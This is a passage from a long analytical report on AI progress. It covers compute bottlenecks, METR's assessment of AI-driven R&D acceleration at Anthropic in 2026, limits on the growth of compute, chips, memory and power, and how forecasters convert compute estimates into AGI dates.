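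Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be as essential as the estimate of σ near zero implies. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that compute and research effort aren't perfect complements, but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because laboratories were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have partly offset the effect of fewer experiments.

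Small experiments may be least informative about the most valuable ideas. In the University of Chicago work for Epoch AI, the improvements that helped most at scale were roughly the ones that took the most compute to find and validate. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research might improve the extrapolation. But if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.

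Forethought guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the exact value makes little difference until AI research labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution, so a shortage of compute would slow the later stages of an acceleration more than its start. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software efficiency would rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Ho's estimate of 15% falls within that range. A smaller acceleration is much easier to reach. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden hold experiment compute constant and estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would deliver more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in under a year. They estimate about a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten years of progress in that time.

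## Has capability growth outpaced compute since 2025?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, capability should be growing faster than growth in training compute can explain. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) examined whether progress had sped up at all, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML.

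Epoch AI judged curves by how well they forecast, because a flexible curve usually fits past data better than a straight line even when it forecasts worse. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the scores available up to a certain date. It measured each curve's error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. In one version, it spread each gain evenly between release dates so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

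The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these three measures, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

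The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index both draw on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Several curves that bend upwards forecast almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models also relies on hindsight, because nobody forecasting in early 2024 would have known to do it.

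The dates don't fit perfectly either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so either the ECI date is several months too early or something else contributed.

Total training compute showed no matching jump in 2024, so capability began to grow faster relative to it. But developers were expanding reinforcement learning and inference from a low base, and the compute used for each grew much faster than the total. Capability may not have outgrown the kinds of compute that were producing the gains. AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused the faster growth, since even the coding tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down in a trial by METR.

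### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a later acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the assessment with two others, had also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models whether feedback from AI to research could sustain an acceleration.

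No outside group had previously had access comparable to METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic provided, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic withheld some information as too sensitive, and certain topics were off limits in the interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

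METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. This is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that came after Anthropic's Mythos model. They are known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, and finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, their scores continue the steeper climb. From public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

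Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its staff still disagree, though most who worked on the project accept the estimate of about 2.

### Ruling out compute

Unchanged growth in training compute would have kept the index rising at about its old pace, so compute could explain the faster rise only if it had started growing faster. METR had Anthropic's internal figures, which outsiders can only estimate, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

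With compute excluded as an explanation for the acceleration, software must contribute far more than twice as much as before. Suppose that Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, that its software efficiency tripled each year before October 2025, and that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Compute then supplied about 9 of the original 15 points a year and software about 6. If compute still supplies 9 of the current 29 points a year, software now supplies 20, so efficiency would have to improve nearly 40-fold a year. If efficiency had instead improved tenfold a year before October 2025, it would now have to improve nearly 400-fold a year.

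Such rates seem too high to be general gains in efficiency. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and dependence on compute, other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast. Developers may instead have found ways to raise scores on checkable tasks without improving models as much elsewhere. METR's conclusion also covers only training compute, so more compute for experiments or more tokens used on each test could have contributed.

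METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also describes as highly uncertain. The estimate is based partly on interviews and surveys, which METR found consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. It applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

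Most of this help comes from AI assisting researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although they saw "signs of life".

### How much faster do researchers work?

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The best-known demonstration is METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased their working time by 19%.

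The tools have improved since, but METR has struggled to repeat the measurement. In February, METR (2026) reported that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained less from AI than those who refused, which biases the estimate downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It believes programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

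The remaining evidence is mostly surveys and informed guesses. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates, from outside the companies, that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast some months later.

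Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its best internal model estimated they were 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

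The amount of code staff produce is easier to measure but no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

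Suppose a researcher used to spend half the working day writing code, and every research result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code means that researchers are replacing some of the other work with code, or that much of the code is less useful than before. A reader of Kwa's post gave an example of the second possibility from their own team, which could test many more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

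Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each one AI did, from 0 to 5. Globaia reports that AI led 1% of the work in March 2026, then 3%, 12%, 14% and 22% in the following months, and 26% in August. In AI-led work, a person sets the request and approves the result. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in August, but none was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of staff 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35% of the time.

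These shares don't convert directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't speed up the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, AI would also have to save a lot of time on the work it assists with, which fits what staff told METR.

### What could make the doubling wrong

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages in full, and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

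In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves outsiders with the benchmark trend as the main evidence they can examine, and the trend depends heavily on how one analyses it:

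| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in the document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other laboratories' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 and 3 both plausible) |

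The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations, and METR doesn't choose between them. Anthropic's models may have trailed the best ones in 2025, in which case part of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other laboratories may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Their older scores would then be too high, which would make the trend look too flat and 1.4 too low.

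METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. One possible reason is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model about five months after OpenAI did. A company that adopts a productive method late will show a sharper acceleration than the overall industry, even if AI contributes nothing to its research.

The AECI mostly measures tasks with clear answers, which can exaggerate a model's practical value. According to a March entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. If the exaggeration stayed constant, it would not distort the measured acceleration, but it would if developers increasingly focused on checkable work.

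Some errors could also make the estimate too low. METR saw signs that certain growth rates had recently risen further, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' practical impact. There is good evidence that capability growth at Anthropic has accelerated, but the factor of two is imprecise.

### Trends beyond Anthropic

The industry-wide ECI gives a partial check. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122 points in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. GPT-5, from August 2025, is set at 150 by definition. The best score rose by about 12 points a year up to GPT-5 and about 19 points a year after it, or 1.6 times as fast. The second rate depends heavily on Fable 5.2 and would be 16 points a year if that model had scored four points lower. The comparison also isn't independent of METR's, because an Anthropic model holds the latest record.

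Revenue provides a check that doesn't rely on benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined growth rate could therefore have risen without either company growing faster than before, because Anthropic made up an increasing share of the total.

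In an August note, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries are closer to the goal of research than test scores are, but the count can also rise because more people are searching or because they report smaller findings.

Anthropic's own assessments have moved towards METR's. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence and overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the November assessment, covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low,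 but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what the company has told investors about this threshold. Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet it, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement is therefore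 partly a forecast and adds little evidence that AI had already doubled the pace. METR's central figures imply that AI alone increased the pace by a factor of about 1.7. McCandlish has promised a fuller report that includes the company's own analysis.

### A single jump or a growing loop

The same data fit two accounts of what happened after October 2025. Progress may have jumped to a faster pace and stayed there, or AI may be speeding up the research that produces better AI, in which case the pace will keep rising. Globaia cites three writers at Scheme, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who argue that one cannot yet tell from METR's report which is correct.

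Scheme suggests that a single larger training run could have caused a jump, and that the true speed-up was by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. METR's finding on compute counts against this, as do the unreleased models that stayed on the steeper trend after Mythos. However, three models that finished training within about four months are a short record.

AI itself could also cause a jump. Researchers work faster when they hand their routine coding to agents, but they can only make that change once. Further acceleration requires each new model to take over more of the work, or to do it much better. The pace could therefore still level off even if METR's 80% figure is right.

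However, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over the year. If other causes temporarily boosted progress in late 2025 and then faded as AI's contribution grew, total progress could have followed a straight line even while the feedback loop was strengthening. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

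If the jump in pace holds steady, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at the old pace, or about 30 points on the AECI at the earlier rate of 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project's model of a feedback loop gives four to five years of progress, or 60 to 75 points, with some chance of much more.

The early months would be less informative. Suppose the pace is twice its old level at the start of 2027 and then grows exponentially, fast enough to produce four and a half years of progress at the old pace by the end of December. Anthropic's best score would rise by about 9 points in the first three months, compared with 7.5 if the pace stayed at twice its old level, and one unusually good or bad model could hide that difference. By the end of June, the score would have risen by about 22 points, compared with 15 at the constant pace.

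## How long can compute keep growing, and what would a slowdown do?

METR saw no compute shortage that would hold Anthropic back within 12 months. It is harder to judge how long compute can keep growing, partly because "compute growth" can refer to the largest training run, the largest data centre, the world's stock of AI chips or one company's spending. These have grown at different rates, and a limit on one may not affect the others for years.

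### Four quantities with different growth rates

Epoch AI estimates all four. It measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 times a year | since 2020 |
| Largest data centre, by computing capacity | 3.3 times a year (doubles every 7 months) | since August 2024 |
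| Largest data centre, by power | 2.3 times a year (doubles every 10 months) | since mid-2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year (doubles every 9 months) | since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3 times | in 2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times a year | as of November 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year | 2023 to autumn 2026 |

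The growth rate of training runs is uncertain for recent years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Training runs have grown faster than data centres partly because the runs last longer. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying that by the largest data centre's 3.3-fold annual growth gives 4.6, close to the growth in training runs, though the figures cover different periods.

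Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs, because a long run misses the better methods that researchers find in the meantime. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027. Compute growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers used more chips at once. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt predicted a similar rate of 3.5 by multiplying 2.6-fold annual growth in spending by a 1.35-fold improvement in computation per dollar.

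The record for the largest data centre rises in jumps. Epoch AI fitted its trend to only ten observations, and simulated errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset, found slower growth for the leading AI supercomputers, with a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI expects the record to stagnate for more than a year, with no site much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million each should then roughly triple the record and return it to its trend by early 2028. The largest site also need not host the largest training run, since a company can split one site among many jobs or link several sites for a single run.

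The 2.5-fold annual growth rate that Epoch AI published in October 2026 is for chip sales, not the stock of chips in use. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI's older figure for total capacity, 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, includes that surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

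Even if spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of computing power would keep growing, because each year's purchases add to it and chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year. If the stock had been growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year before spending levelled off, it would then grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips improve. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a dollar may have bought less computing power than the long-run trend suggests.

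### How companies divide their compute

A company's training runs can grow at a different rate from its total compute, because final training takes only a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and the other half to serve customers. The share for research and development was larger in 2024.

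Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public, with final runs taking 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

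If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of its total compute. Suppose that total then triples in a year. The runs can grow sixfold if the company raises their share to 10%, but only 1.8-fold if customer demand pushes it down to 3%.

OpenAI could raise the share substantially. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At a third of their peak speed, these could have done all the computation in Grok 4's training run in about ten days.

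Customer demand competes with training for compute, and developers can't simply give training priority because they need revenue from customers to pay for later training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a rough estimate that the supply of tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. Efficiency gains relieve some of this pressure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

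A company's compute can also grow faster than the world's stock if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years. Once they held that much, their compute could grow little faster than the world's stock.

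### Money, chips, memory and power

Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, continued fourfold growth in compute would require this investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers investment growth this fast feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors.

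Campbell Hutcheson, also of Epoch AI, concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Recent revenue supports this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, while Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even nearly $700 billion of investment by the largest cloud companies would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Money could therefore be plentiful for the next year or two and still run short by the end of the decade.

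Chip factories could become a limit at about the same time. Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity went to AI chips. That share can double fewer than three times before further growth requires new factories. He expected a shortage of either factories or investment to slow compute growth by around 2029.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations, in 2025. This low share leaves AI room to grow, because the designers can outbid makers of phones and personal computers for the rest. Epoch AI nevertheless expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as AI takes more of the newest production capacity (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

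Memory is already scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The four designers used nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

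This shortage has limited growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Packaging, which joins memory to logic, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but that bottleneck eased as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded production. Memory suppliers might also expand, but customers would have to wait for the new production lines.

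Forecasts for power are less specific. Epoch AI calls power a key constraint, but its earlier study of scaling to 2030 concluded that neither power nor the other inputs would clearly stop growth before then. Local power shortages have already occurred. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI used mobile generators at its first Colossus site because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity.

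Developers can also spread a training run across several sites, or pay more for electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, so expensive power adds relatively little to the total cost. More efficient chips help as well. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies about 40% more computing capacity per watt each year. OpenAI also seems to expect to find the power, since its internal forecast is for at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 in 2025.

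### Time horizons in a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They used two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, the pace of software progress depends on experiment compute. A higher β means ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more.

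While experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. This ratio plays the same role as r, the returns to software research. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then:

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when software stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant, citing the steady growth of both the horizon and compute from 2019 to 2025. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

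Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

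The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only two years late. But if γ falls as compute grows, as the levelling off might suggest, the delay grows to seven years.

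The forecast also depends on how fast horizons grow before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues started from a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months, while METR's later figures give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The best model had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours by spring 2026, and reaching one month of work, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would happen in the summer of 2027, before the assumed slowdown. The date is very uncertain because METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, but a compute slowdown in 2028 may come too late to delay this milestone.

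### How soon would progress slow?

Greenblatt tentatively expects AI progress to slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth slows. If compute growth slowed in 2029, progress would slow in 2031 or 2032. This lag is consistent with his view that better algorithms, rather than growth in total training compute, produced most of the progress in the two years before May 2025. He thought a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods would not have been much worse than the best models of the time.

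Such a lag could arise in several ways. The stock of chips keeps growing for years after purchases level off. Developers can move compute from experiments to final training, although this would eventually slow their research. Researchers can also keep finding improvements with the chips they have.

We can use the software equation from Whitfill and colleagues to estimate roughly how long those improvements might continue. If software efficiency is tripling every year, β and λ both equal 1, and experiment compute suddenly stops growing, the growth rate of software efficiency halves after about 11 months and falls to a third after 22. Over two years, software efficiency rises 3.2-fold instead of ninefold. Whitfill and colleagues leave this gradual adjustment out of their forecast because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly. It takes longer when compute grows slowly, so progress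 would slow somewhat later than they predict.

The size of the delay depends most on whether AI can speed up software research without a matching increase in experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume it can't, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, but they acknowledge others may disagree. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

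Automated AI researchers could make a much larger difference because their numbers and abilities could grow far faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected compute limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this. It also thought AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

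The earlier example of a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute shows how much this matters. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of training compute halves, so that it grows 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold:

| Software progress after the slowdown | Software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compute slowdown, for comparison | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
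| Continues at its old pace | 3 times | 6.7 times | 3.6 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.7 times | 3.9 times | 5.1 |
| Speeds up enough to offset the slowdown | 6.7 times | 15 times | 2.6 |

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to the last case. METR found that progress had accelerated without faster growth in training compute, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year, so the assessment can't show how much AI researchers would achieve if the supply of chips for their experiments grew much more slowly.

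## How forecasters turn compute into dates

Halving the growth of training compute would delay a milestone six months away only slightly, but would delay one ten years away by a lot. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, which nobody can measure until an AI reaches it. Early forecasters based this estimate on the human brain, while more recent ones extrapolate from what AI can already do.

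### Requirements based on the brain

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive roughly when computers matched that speed. The AI Futures Project reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

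In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared its training with several biological processes, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs by the age of thirty, about 10²⁴ operations at Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ a second. The largest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted six anchors to produce a probability distribution for the FLOP a developer would need with the methods of 2020.

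She then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year:

effective compute = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency since 2020

The chance that a developer could train transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's effective compute. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best guesses gave a chance of 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

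Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model also based its compute requirement on the brain, but allowed AI to speed up its own development. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The forecaster chooses the gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of these tasks and the amount it needs to do all of them. As effective compute grows across that gap, AI takes over more tasks and adds to research effort. Software then improves faster, which raises effective compute further. The narrower the gap, the shorter and more abrupt the speed-up. Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040, and the median settings of GATE, a later Epoch AI model that uses the same approach, put it in 2034.

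### Requirements based on what AI can do

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 uses a benchmark instead of the brain to estimate how much compute is needed. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such an AI would have on METR's tasks, then extends the trend of time horizon against effective compute to find how much effective compute that horizon requires. The model then simulates compute, staff and AI's help with research to estimate when a company would have that much.

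The forecast date depends heavily on the shape of the extended trend. The AI Futures Project prefers a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Daniel Kokotajlo replaced this curve with a plain exponential, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, gave 2030.

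Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this dependence on time horizons a huge weakness. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, which use AI company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at leading companies. The second has a simple version. If u is the speed-up factor and u − 1 doubles every T months, then:

months until Automated Coder = T · log₂[(u at Automated Coder − 1) / (u today − 1)]

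Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. Those estimates imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast today, the date would be about a year later. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would be November 2027.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff are the main evidence for the doubling time. The reported speed-up, u, rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 doubled every two months. Part of that rise came from one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The method depends heavily on such self-reports. Starting from the 12-fold speed-up in the October poll, which covered all kinds of work, the same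 formula would reach a 20-fold speed-up in about four months.

Revenue is a cruder guide. In December the AI Futures Project noted that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off long before that, and nobody knows how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

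In August, the simulation gave similar dates whether it used time horizons, coding speed-up or revenue, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models, because the same people chose the settings and the rest of the simulation was the same each time.

### An illustration of how dates respond

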